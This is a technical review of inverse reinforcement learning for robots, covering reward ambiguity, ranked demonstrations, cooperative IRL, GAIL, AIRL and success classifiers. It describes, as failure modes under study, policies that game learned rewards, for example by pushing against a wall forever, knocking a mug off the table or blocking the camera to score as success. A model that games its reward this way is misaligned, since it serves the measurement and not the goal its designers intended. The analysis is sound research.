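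Suppose a ring-shaped corridor has four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, and a charger between cell 4 and cell 1. A wall separates the charger from cell 1, so the robot can reach it only by moving right from cell 4. The true reward is $-1$ per step until the robot reaches the charger, without discounting. A person demonstrates the task by steering the robot to the right.

We can shape this reward using minus the distance to the charger as the potential $\Phi$, which is $-4,-3,-2,-1$ in the four cells and 0 at the charger. A step right then earns $-1+1=0$, a step left earns $-1-1=-2$, and pushing left against the wall in cell 1 earns $-1$. The reward for reaching the charger quickly has become a reward for the action "move right". Both rewards predict the same behaviour, including how often the person makes each mistake, so no number of demonstrations in this corridor can distinguish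 them.

Then someone moves the wall to the other side of the charger, between it and cell 4. The only way to the charger is now to the left. For a robot in cell 4, the totals are:

| Behaviour | True reward | Reward for moving right |
|---|---|---|
| Push right against the wall for 20 steps | −20 | 0 |
| Go left to the charger in 4 steps | −4 | −7 |

Under the second reward, the best policy pushes against the wall forever.

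This is consistent with the shaping theorem, which holds for any dynamics but only covers bonuses computed from the state the robot actually reaches. A robot that pushes against the new wall stays in cell 4, so its bonus would be $\Phi(4)-\Phi(4)=0$, its total reward for each push would be $-1$, and it would go left. The learned reward depends only on state and action, so "right" in cell 4 gets the same reward as it did in the old corridor, where it led to the charger. Making the reward depend on the next state doesn't fully solve the problem. In the old corridor, the robot could not choose "right" in cell 4 and stay there, so the demonstrations don't constrain the reward for that transition.

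A reward of this kind is easy to produce by accident. Setting $V$ to zero in the first formula leaves $r(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)$, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a myopic reward. It fits perfectly but contains only the copied policy, so it gives a robot in a new setting no advantage over behavioural cloning. Changes of setting are normal in robotics. A new gripper changes what each command does, and so does moving from a simulator to a real arm.

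### What narrows the set

The most direct remedy is to collect demonstrations in more than one environment. With the wall in its second position, the person would steer left, which a reward for moving right can't explain. Cao and colleagues proved that demonstrations under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, or two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant, provided the person's aims stay the same in both. In the laptop example, a second table layout similarly made it possible to distinguish two penalties.

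The designer can also restrict the reward to depend only on the state, so that it can't be attached to an action such as "move right". According to Kang, demonstrations determine such a reward up to a constant exactly when only constant potentials have a shaping term that doesn't depend on the action. The first corridor meets this condition. From cell 2 the robot can reach cell 1 or cell 3, so a potential whose shaping term doesn't depend on the action must be equal in those two cells. For the same reason, it must be equal in cells 2 and 4, and in cell 3 and the charger. In cell 1 the robot can push against the wall and stay there or move to cell 2, so the potential must be equal in those cells too. It is therefore the same everywhere. AIRL, a neural method covered in the next section, relies on this restriction. However, a state-only reward can't penalise actions themselves, such as large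 motor commands.

Economists usually fix the reward of one action in each state instead. A classic study of when to replace bus engines fixed the reward of replacement by taking its cost as given. Fixing this value leaves only one solution for $V$, and the first formula then gives the rest of the reward. Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction because it still allows any preferences over actions. However, the fixed value has to be right if the reward is to be used in a new environment.

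Suppose the robot in the corridor can also wait, and the discount factor is 0.9. Waiting truly costs 1 per step, so a designer who enters $-1$ recovers the true reward. Entering 0 seems natural too, but the potential that makes waiting worth 0 is $-10$ in every cell, and the reward for moving right in cell 4 becomes $-1+0+10=9$. This does no harm in the old corridor, where the robot collects the 9 only once. After the wall moves, the robot collects 9 every time it pushes right.

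*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) assumes a correct normalisation and studies the estimation errors that remain. Estimating the reward first and then treating it as known in the new environment passes its errors directly into the new policy's value estimates. Solving for the reward and the new values together removes the leading part of that error. The paper tests this in a simulator of sepsis treatment, not on a robot.

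Without further data, one can still choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, select a single representative by least squares, which they present as a convention that doesn't remove the ambiguity. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort the options by attitude to risk. Many algorithms use any reward that fits, in the hope that it is the right one. A cautious designer can look for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all candidates, but this is hard to compute and may be too conservative. Lazzati and Metelli prefer an average, so they plan with the mean of a bounded set of candidate rewards. The bounds need care because giving equal weight to all rewards between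 $-1$ and $1$ makes some policies more likely than others before anyone has seen a demonstration.

### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

All of this assumes that the demonstrator follows the model, and people often don't. Impatience can look like a preference, as can a mistake repeated every time. For example, a person with a discount factor of 0.7 per step prefers a reward of 1 now to a reward of 2 in three steps, because $2\times0.7^3\approx0.69$. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 will conclude from this choice that the later outcome has a reward of at most about 1.03.

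Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, calculated how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a given limit. They conclude that very mild departures can cause very large errors. The logarithm in the first formula suggests one way this can happen. If someone takes one action once in 1,000 times and another once in 100,000, the probabilities differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the inferred rewards differ by $\ln100\approx4.6$. That is about the same as the gap between two options when a person chooses one of them 99 times out of 100. A few slips of the hand, or their absence from the data, can therefore shift the inferred reward a lot. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show that every practical method fails this badly, but a good fit to the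 demonstrations is still weak evidence that the inferred reward is correct.

One response is to model the demonstrator's mistakes too. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, describes doing this by adding known human biases to the model by hand or by learning the model of the demonstrator from data. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that the second approach can't work from behaviour alone.

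Their argument splits a person into a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward into a policy, mistakes included. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$. Many pairs produce the same policy, among them these:

- The person wants exactly what they did and plans perfectly.
- The person wants the opposite of what they did and always picks the worst action.
- The person wants nothing, and the planner outputs the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

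Someone who spills while pouring may be clumsy and want a dry table, or skilled and want that exact puddle. A preference for simplicity gives no reason to choose the true explanation and may count against it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The shortest program for any pair that fits can be used to produce the policy, by running the pair's planner on its reward, and a short fixed addition then turns the policy into any of the three pairs above. Each of those three is therefore at most a constant amount longer than the simplest pair that fits. The true pair is probably longer, since it has to describe both what people want and how they go wrong, and the policy alone doesn't contain that division.

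This problem is deeper than the one in the corridor. It remains even if the observer knows the person's complete policy, including what they would do in situations that never arose, so moving the wall doesn't help. Somebody has to supply an assumption about which behaviour counts as a mistake, because it can't be learned from more recordings. For example, if a person spills something and reaches for a cloth, an observer will infer that the spill was an accident, but only by assuming that people clean up what they didn't intend. Learning from people isn't hopeless, though, because even a rough assumption, such as that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, removes the second pair.

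### Declaring how bad each demonstrator may be

A weaker assumption than a full model of human error is a limit on its cost. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, take several imperfect demonstrators and declare for each one, $k$, the largest amount $\varepsilon_k$ by which their return may fall short of the best possible. They keep every reward $r$ that satisfies

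$$\max_{\pi}J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_k)\le\varepsilon_k\quad\text{for every }k,$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under $r$, scaled so that the limits have a fixed meaning. The limits don't specify what kind of mistakes the demonstrators make. Each additional demonstrator can only shrink the set of rewards or leave it as it was. A constant reward always survives, so Kim and colleagues pick the surviving reward that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be poor, such as a random one.

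The experiments used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 teleporting portals that serve as shortcuts. In the harder test, each demonstrator knew only one portal and otherwise walked as if there were none. The score measured how far the best policy under the true reward fell short of optimal under the learned reward, with 0 as the ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the new method's score fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while that of a maximum entropy baseline went from 0.564 to 0.550. The baseline fits the pooled behaviour, and 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignore any given portal, so ignoring portals looks like a preference. The new method only needs each portal to be known by at least one demonstrator.

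The test favours the new method in one respect, because its demonstrators are ignorant in a consistent way and the maximum entropy model assumes random errors. But people often make consistent errors too. Setting the limits is a larger difficulty. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while watching performance. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that the limits can't be determined from the demonstrations alone.

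### Ranked demonstrations

A person who can't say how bad a demonstration is can often say which of two is better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used such rankings to learn rewards that lead to better performance than any of the demonstrations. Their method, T-REX, trains a neural network $r_\theta$ that scores each observation. For two recordings $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$, it adds up the scores and treats the totals as strengths in a Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons:

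$$P(\tau_j\succ\tau_i)=\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}{e^{R_\theta(\tau_i)}+e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}},\qquad R_\theta(\tau)=\sum_{s\in\tau}r_\theta(s).$$

The loss is $-\log P(\tau_j\succ\tau_i)$, summed over pairs in which $\tau_j$ ranks higher. If the predicted rewards total 5 for the better recording and 3 for the worse one, the model gives the correct order a probability of 88 percent and the loss is 0.13. If the totals are reversed, the loss is 2.13, and training raises the better recording's total relative to the worse one's. Ordinary reinforcement learning then uses $r_\theta$ as its reward. The method needs no recorded actions.

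Standard IRL looks for a reward under which the demonstrator does well, which limits the robot to the demonstrator's level of performance. A ranking instead shows a direction of improvement. If recordings of 40, 80 and 120 ml transfers are ranked from worst to best, a network that learns to score by fill level will probably score 200 ml higher than any of them. It may score an overflowing cup even higher, because none of the recordings showed an overflow.

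In the Atari experiments, T-REX learned from 12 ranked recordings of a partly trained player per game and beat the best recording in seven of eight games. In Breakout, its policy averaged 221, while the best recording scored 32. The exception was Hero, where its policy scored 0 and the best recording scored 13,235. The method still worked with about 15 percent of pairs in the wrong order. Most of the rankings came from the true game scores, and a robot in a kitchen has no such score.

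D-REX, from *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), produces the ranking without a person. It clones the demonstrator's behaviour, runs the clone with increasing amounts of random action, and ranks the noisier runs lower. In the game Beam Rider, the best demonstration scored 2,216 and the D-REX policy averaged 7,220, but in Pong the policy did worse than the demonstrator. The method assumes that noise makes performance worse, which is plausible for a competent demonstrator but less so for one whose behaviour is already close to random.

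Rankings don't determine which reward is true either. Kim and colleagues constructed cases in which the ranking estimator stays a fixed distance from a correct reward, even when the demonstrators are arbitrarily close to optimal. Ranking also requires one demonstrator to be better than another, so it can't order two people who are equally good at different parts of a task.

In principle, comparing short clips can reveal the potential that demonstrations leave undetermined, because shaping adds different amounts to clips that start and end in different places. But this depends on how people judge the clips. Under the corridor's true reward, one step left and one step right both earn −1, so they should tie. A person would probably prefer the step right because it brings the robot closer to the charger, and a reward model trained on such answers with the Bradley-Terry loss would learn to reward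 moving right.

### A robot that knows it doesn't know

The methods so far treat the demonstrator as someone who does the task while the robot watches. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model the two as players in one game. They share a reward, but only the person knows its parameters $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability distribution over $\theta$ and updates it as the person acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best joint strategy depends only on the current state and the robot's beliefs, so the game can be solved as a planning problem in which $\theta$ is a hidden part of the state. The robot never has to commit to a single reward, and both players have reason to put some effort into improving its beliefs about $\theta$.

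The person's best demonstration may then differ from their best performance of the task. In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person first makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta=0.48$, so staples are worth slightly more. A person who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.04. The robot concludes only that $\theta$ is below one half and makes 90 staples, for a total value of $92\times0.52=47.84$. If the person instead makes one of each, they lose 0.04 on their own items, but the robot can infer that the two are worth nearly the same and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. Making one of each gives the person a higher total whenever $\theta$ lies between $41/92$ and $51/92$.

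A standard IRL algorithm would misinterpret this person's choice because it assumes they are maximising the reward from their own two items. The cooperative robot interprets the choice correctly because it treats it as teaching. But it also relies on a demanding model of the demonstrator, since the person has to anticipate how the robot will interpret each action and the robot has to assume that they do. If the person at $\theta=0.48$ isn't teaching and just makes two staples, the robot infers that $\theta$ is below $41/92$ and makes 90 staples.

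## Learning a neural reward and a policy together

The 2008 version of maximum entropy IRL needs hand-chosen features, a known model of what each action does, and a set of states small enough to go through after every gradient step. A robot arm that puts plates in a rack meets none of these conditions. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) keeps the exponential model of the demonstrator, but replaces the weighted features with a neural network and estimates the sum over all trajectories from the robot's own attempts.

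### Estimating the sum by sampling

The sum $Z$ adds up $e^{R_\theta(\tau)}$ over every possible trajectory $\tau$, where $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the total reward that a network with parameters $\theta$ gives the trajectory. Suppose a controller produces $M$ trajectories, and $q(\tau)$ is its probability of producing $\tau$. Then

$$Z\approx\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

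Dividing by $q$, which statisticians call importance weighting, corrects for the controller taking some paths more often than others. Suppose a controller carries the cup around the laptop in eight of ten attempts and over it in two. Each attempt around the laptop contributes $e^{R(\text{around})}/0.8$ and each attempt over it contributes $e^{R(\text{over})}/0.2$, so the average over the ten attempts is $e^{R(\text{around})}+e^{R(\text{over})}$.

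The gradient is still the demonstrated average minus the expected one, but the expected one is now a weighted average over the samples:

$$\nabla L=\frac1N\sum_{i\in\text{demos}}\nabla R_\theta(\tau_i)-\sum_{j}\frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}\nabla R_\theta(\tau_j),\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

This estimate is poor if the controller rarely produces the trajectories that matter. An arm moving at random almost never racks a plate, so its samples miss the largest terms of the sum. The ideal controller would produce each trajectory with probability proportional to $e^{R_\theta(\tau)}$, and training a policy on the entropy-regularised objective leads towards exactly that. Improving the policy therefore also improves the estimate of $Z$, and the method alternates between the two:

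1. Run the current controller a few times and add the trajectories to a pool.
2. Update the reward network on the demonstrations and the pool.
3. Improve the controller by one limited step under the new reward, then return to step 1.

Earlier algorithms solved a whole reinforcement learning problem after every change to the reward, whereas this method takes only one policy step. That step doesn't require a dynamics model in advance because it fits simple linear dynamics to the latest attempts.

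A network with thousands of parameters can also fit the demonstrations in useless ways. If the pool contains only the robot's attempts, the network can raise the reward of the demonstrations without limit, and in practice it often did. Finn and colleagues therefore added demonstrations to the pool. They also penalised rewards that changed abruptly along a trajectory or fell as a demonstration went on. In a simulated test without the penalty on abrupt changes, the robot failed to get a peg into its hole.

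### Plates and almonds

The tests on a real robot used one seven-joint arm of a PR2, which received motor torques 20 times a second for five seconds. People demonstrated each task 20 to 30 times by moving the arm by hand.

In the first task, the arm had to put a plate into a particular slot of a dish rack without breaking it. A hand-written reward produced motion so aggressive that it cracked a plate. With a learned reward, the success rate was 100 percent after 90 sampled attempts, compared with 0 percent for an earlier method that drew all its samples from a fixed distribution. The learned reward also worked for training new policies for other slots.

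The second task was to pour 15 almonds into a cup whose position the robot could get only from camera features. The policy trained alongside the reward landed 84.7 percent of the almonds in the cup, compared with 10 percent for the earlier method. But when the researchers froze the reward and used it to train a fresh policy for a new cup position, only 34 percent landed. The reward seems to have been accurate mainly near the trajectories it was trained on. Finn and colleagues concluded that one can keep the policy and discard the reward. They also tried to learn a reward directly from pixels, without success.

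### GAIL: a classifier as the reward

If the reward will be discarded, the robot may not need one. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) first derives which policy results from IRL followed by reinforcement learning. The derivation uses the *occupancy measure* $\rho_\pi(s,a)$, which counts how often policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, with later visits discounted. If the reward can be any function, the final policy has exactly the expert's occupancy measure. This is equivalent to Abbeel and Ng's feature matching with a separate feature for every state-action pair.

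Exact matching is useless with a finite set of demonstrations. Almost every state-action pair in a large environment has a recorded count of zero, and the policy would have to avoid them all. The method, GAIL, instead minimises a smoother measure of the difference between the two distributions, which a classifier can estimate. This classifier, the *discriminator*, outputs the probability $D(s,a)$ that a pair came from the expert and not from the policy. (Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round.) Its training maximises

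$$E_{\text{expert}}\left[\log D(s,a)\right]+E_{\pi}\left[\log\left(1-D(s,a)\right)\right].$$

Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy. The policy's reward is $-\log(1-D(s,a))$, where $D(s,a)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the state-action pair came from the expert. The reward is therefore higher for behaviour that the discriminator rates as more likely to be the expert's. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, where an image generator trains against a classifier that separates real images from generated ones.

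On nine simulated control tasks, GAIL usually reached at least 70 percent of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. It matched the expert on a simulated humanoid, where behavioural cloning never got above 60 percent. However, GAIL needed about as much practice as the expert had needed to learn from the true reward. That much practice is practical in a simulator but much less so on a physical robot arm.

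The discriminator can't serve as a reward afterwards. For a given policy, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)},$$

where $\rho_E$ is the expert's occupancy measure. A pair that the expert visits three times as often as the policy has $D^*=0.75$ and a reward of 1.39. Once the policy visits it equally often, $D^*$ is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69. At convergence this holds for every pair, so every action earns 0.69 and a new policy trained on that reward would have nothing to learn. Saving the discriminator earlier doesn't help much, because it then favours whatever that particular policy was doing too rarely.

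### AIRL: a reward that outlasts training

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that something useful remains at the end. In their method, AIRL, it has the form

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a|s)}.$$

The policy's probability $\pi(a|s)$ is available, so only $f$ has to be learned. The policy's reward is $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a)-\log\pi(a|s)$, so the policy maximises the entropy-regularised objective with $f$ as the reward. At convergence the policy matches the expert's and $D$ is again one half everywhere, but now $e^{f}=\pi$, so $f$ equals the logarithm of the expert's policy and isn't constant.

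That is still the myopic reward, which in the corridor would go on rewarding "move right" after the wall had moved. So Fu and colleagues split $f$ into two networks:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The second and third terms are a potential-based shaping bonus. They can account for the part of $f$ that depends on where actions lead in the training environment, so $g$ can represent the reward itself. In the ideal case, $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant and $h$ equals the value function plus a constant.

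The proof requires several conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state, and so does $g$.
- Each action in the training environment has one certain outcome.
- The expert follows the maximum entropy model, and training reaches its optimum.
- A chain of states connects any two states, such that each neighbouring pair in the chain can follow from some common state in one step.

The corridor satisfies the last condition, but a chessboard where every move takes the robot to a square of the other colour doesn't. $g$ could include a bonus on black squares and a penalty on white ones that cancels it exactly, and the demonstrations would look the same. If the robot later became able to stand still, it would collect the bonus by staying on black. Fu and colleagues also proved a converse. If the true reward depends only on the state, so must any reward that gives the same best policy under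 all possible dynamics.

"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested transfer on two simulated tasks. In the first, a point learned to reach a goal in a maze by going around a wall on the left, but at test time the opening was on the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and then its two front legs were shrunk and disabled. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward turned the body to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. The reward transferred only partly, since this policy scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward and −59 for GAIL's original policy in the damaged body. Restricting the reward to states can also lower the score when the robot and environment stay the same. On the "half-cheetah", a simulated running robot, AIRL scored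 892 with the restriction and 1,840 without it.

AIRL's discriminator outlived these experiments. VICE, a method for learning from pictures of finished tasks, reuses it.

### Unstable training and visual shortcuts

The GAIL and AIRL experiments used synthetic demonstrations from policies trained by reinforcement learning, which behave more regularly than people. According to *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), discriminators overfit more easily to the quirks of human demonstrations and need stronger regularisation. AIRL's reward formula works best with synthetic demonstrations, but GAIL's $-\log(1-D)$ does better with human ones.

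Training can also become unstable because the reward keeps changing. Each discriminator update changes what the policy should do, and the updated policy then produces different data for the discriminator to train on. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the instability to fragile approximations and sensitivity to training settings.

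Stable training metrics don't guarantee a good policy either. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark built on a table-top ball game, GAIL's discriminator settled at an accuracy of 55 to 60 percent, close to the 50 percent expected when a policy matches its expert, but the policy still played badly. Its actions may have differed in size from the expert's, which would let the discriminator tell the two apart regardless of how well the policy played. Even so, probing the discriminator showed that its score rose steadily as the player's peg got closer to the ball, a pattern that could sensibly guide a hand-written reward.

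Camera images contain many more such irrelevant differences. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) used 100 human demonstrations to train simulated arms to lift a red block. An improved version of GAIL scored about 165 out of 200, but only about 30 when the researchers added two irrelevant blocks to the table. The discriminator had memorised the blocks' starting positions in the 100 demonstrations, so it could identify an expert's episode from the first frame, whatever the arm did afterwards.

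Two checks support this explanation. The same method did much better when training episodes started from the same block positions as the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use those positions to identify the expert. The discriminator also rated the demonstrations it had trained on close to 1, but rated 25 new human demonstrations below 0.5, as if the policy had produced them.

The problem grows as the policy improves. Early in training, the discriminator can distinguish the expert from the policy because only the expert lifts the block. Once the policy lifts it too, only irrelevant differences remain, and a reward based on them no longer guides the arm. Ordinary regularisation can't fix this, because the discriminator needs block positions as input to detect a lift.

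Żołna and colleagues' remedy uses the first ten frames of each episode. Neither the expert nor the robot has started the task by then, so any difference between their frames must be irrelevant to it. Whenever the discriminator classifies these frames correctly at least half the time, the method reverses its training signal on them, which trains the discriminator to stop relying on such differences. With this change, the score on the crowded table rose to about 180. The remedy covers only differences visible in the early frames, and the tests were all in simulation.

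The same weakness explains why these methods usually need demonstrations in the robot's own body. In another test, changing the gripper's colour from light to dark between the demonstrations and training made GAIL worse. A human hand differs from a gripper far more than that, so a discriminator could separate the two sets of images perfectly without learning anything about the task. AIRL in its original form also needs the expert's actions recorded as commands the robot could have given, which a video of a hand doesn't contain.

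### IRL without an opponent

Several newer methods avoid training a discriminator against the policy. Chen and colleagues show that a number of them all maximise the probability of the expert's actions under the policy that the learned reward implies. Some, such as IQ-Learn, learn only the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action and then compute the reward from it. This takes less computation, but the learned values also encode the dynamics of the training environment, so the reward may not transfer. Others keep a separate reward network and alternate one policy improvement with one reward update, much as guided cost learning did.

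Chen and colleagues' own algorithm, PIRO, belongs with the latter and limits the size of each reward update. They prove that small enough updates never make the expert's behaviour less probable. The proof assumes that the policy for each reward is exact, which it isn't in practice. PIRO matched or beat earlier methods on simulated robots and also modelled recorded animal behaviour. It hasn't yet been tested on a physical robot.

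*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates learning the policy from learning the reward. First, an ordinary classifier estimates the demonstrator's policy from recorded states and actions. The policy alone does not determine the value $V(s)$, so the method then fixes it with a normalisation, such as a known reward for one action.

Suppose the robot can wait, waiting leaves the state unchanged and costs 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The earlier formula for the reward, applied to waiting, becomes

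$$-1=\log\pi(\text{wait}|s)+V(s)-0.9\,V(s).$$

If the demonstrator waits 13.5 percent of the time in some state, the logarithm of that probability is $-2$ and the state's value must be 10. People wait less often where waiting loses them more. If the demonstrator moves right from that state 60 percent of the time and the move leads to a state worth 12, the reward for the move is $\log0.6+10-0.9\times12\approx-1.3$.

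In general, even the reference action changes the state, so the values depend on one another, and the method solves for them by repeated regression on the recorded transitions. The robot doesn't need to practise, and there is no second network that could make training unstable. But the method relies on a correct normalisation and magnifies errors in the estimated policy. In this example, an error of 0.3 in the logarithm for waiting shifts the state's value by 3. One experiment has 20 possible actions, but none uses a robot.

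The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) lists related work that addresses other weaknesses. SPRINQL learns from recorded demonstrations of mixed quality without adversarial training. Masked IRL uses a language model to identify which parts of the state matter from a description of the task, which is another way to stop a reward from depending on irrelevant objects.

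### Adversarial training on robots in 2026

GAIL and AIRL now serve mostly as baselines, but methods derived from them are in use, especially for legged robots. *Partial Motion Imitation for Learning Cart Pushing with Legged Manipulators* (2026) describes adversarial motion priors as widely adopted. In these methods, the discriminator compares short changes of state and needs no expert actions. The paper's own variant compares only selected joints, so a robot can imitate part of a reference motion while the rest of its body does something else.

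Manipulation from camera images has been harder. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) describes training real arms from 10 to 15 demonstrations per task, without recorded actions, a given reward or any pretraining. The system, MPAIL2, learns a reward network that gives high values to changes seen in the demonstrations and low values to those in the robot's own data. It also learns to predict the results of actions, and uses these predictions to compare many plans before each move. The prediction model trains separately from the reward network. In simulation, when the reward network's errors were also used to train the prediction model, the prediction model's internal representation collapsed in four of five runs.

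The success rates on the real arms, in percent, were:

| Method | Push a block | Pick and place | Mug on a plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPAIL2, best checkpoint | 100 | 82 | 55 |
| MPAIL2, last checkpoint | 62 | 68 | 35 |
| Without planning, best checkpoint | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| Without planning or prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behavioural cloning, with actions | 94 | 12 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning, with rewards and actions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

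Pick-and-place took under 40 minutes of training. Within about ten minutes the arm learned to try again after missing the object, which a cloned policy didn't do. The zeros reflect the short training time as well as the methods, because every method got the same amount of practice. Han and colleagues didn't run their AIRL-style version on the real arms because it had almost never succeeded in simulation.

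The gap between the first two rows shows that the old instability persists. On block pushing, the final policy performed well below both its best checkpoint and simple cloning. The researchers found the best checkpoint by testing the saved ones for success, and a user without such tests wouldn't know when to stop training.

In another experiment, the system saw only video from a camera beside the table. It learned to push the block in 63 percent of trials, compared with 26 percent for cloning with actions. But the videos showed the same robot arm doing the task, and Han and colleagues leave learning from other bodies to future work.

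## Success classifiers trained on pictures of the finished task

A person who can't steer a robot through a task can often still produce the finished result by hand. They can put a mug on a coaster, photograph it, move it slightly and photograph it again. The pictures don't need recorded actions or a visible hand or arm, so the difference between a human body and a robot's matters less. But they show only the result, so the robot has to learn which actions produce it.

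### The simplest version and how it fails

The simplest approach is to collect pictures of failures as well, label each image $s$ with $y=1$ for success or $y=0$ for failure, and train a classifier on them. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's success probability:

$$r(s)=\log p(y=1\mid s).$$

The reward is the log of the success probability, so an image with a probability of 0.99 earns about $-0.01$, one with 0.5 earns $-0.69$, and one with 0.01 earns $-4.6$. The robot is therefore penalized for every step at which the task looks unfinished. According to Singh and colleagues, the log-probability often rises smoothly as the robot approaches the goal. In that case the reward is dense, even though people gave only yes-or-no labels.

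When a policy trains against a classifier that no longer changes, reinforcement learning searches for images with a high score, including images unlike any in the training set, where the classifier may be badly wrong. Suppose every failure picture shows the mug standing on the bare table. The classifier may have learned that any image without a mug on the bare table is a success. A robot that knocks the mug to the floor, or blocks the camera with its gripper, would then collect nearly the full reward. Ruling this out would require failure pictures of every situation the robot could bring about, and nobody can collect those in advance. When Singh and colleagues tried a fixed classifier on three real-robot tasks, the trained policies did not succeed at any of them.

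### VICE: asking how to make an event happen

In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) proposed VICE, a method that keeps training the classifier along with the policy. They derived it by treating success as an event the robot should make happen.

Let $e_t=1$ mean that the event occurs at step $t$, and write its probability as

$$p(e_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)=e^{r(s_t,a_t)}.$$

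This works for any bounded reward, because subtracting a constant makes every reward zero or less. Now imagine a robot that picks its actions at random, and suppose that the event happened at every step. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each trajectory under that condition:

$$p(\tau\mid e_{1:T}=1)\ \propto\ p(s_1)\prod_t p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,e^{r(s_t,a_t)}.$$

If each action has only one possible outcome, this distribution over trajectories is the maximum entropy model from inverse reinforcement learning. Finding the policy whose trajectories best match it, without changing the physics, is equivalent to maximising the entropy-regularised objective with reward $r=\log p(e_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)$. This is the theoretical reason for using the logarithm of the probability.

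A designer can also ask for the event to happen at least once, which suits a task with a finish line. The value of an action then becomes

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\log\left(p(e_t=1)+p(e_t=0)\,E\left[e^{V(s_{t+1})}\right]\right),$$

where both event probabilities depend on $s_t$ and $a_t$. The choice can change what the robot prefers. Suppose one plan has success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 at two successive steps, and another has 0.9 and 0.05. The first plan is better if the event must happen at both steps (0.25 against 0.045), and the second is better if once is enough (0.905 against 0.75). In a simulated throwing task, both versions kept the block at about the same average distance from its target, but asking for the event once brought it closer at its nearest point, 0.25 compared with 0.36.

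The event probability still has to be learned from the pictures. Fu and colleagues treat the success examples as samples from $p(s,a\mid e=1)$ and fit a model that makes them likely. Their method, VICE, does this with AIRL's discriminator, which compares $e^{f(s,a)}$ with the policy's probability $\pi(a\mid s)$, where $f$ represents the log-probability of the event. The success examples are the positives, and whatever the policy has just visited supplies the negatives, so nobody has to collect failures in advance. If the policy finds an image with a wrongly high score, that image is added to the negatives at the next update and its score falls.

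The 2018 experiments were all in simulation. In one, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away. It ended 0.64 metres from the goal on average with VICE, but 2.71 metres away with a fixed classifier trained on success states and states from a random policy. A robot that received the true reward, 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere, ended 1.61 metres away. VICE probably did better than the true reward because its learned score also rewards getting closer. But VICE used a lot of data, including 10,000 success examples for an object-pushing task, and each example had to include an action as well as a state.

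### When the robot's successes count as failures

VICE labels every state the policy visits as a negative, so once the robot starts to succeed, its successes are mislabeled. The reward remains usable because similar images are also among the positives, and the classifier scores these successes somewhere between the two labels.

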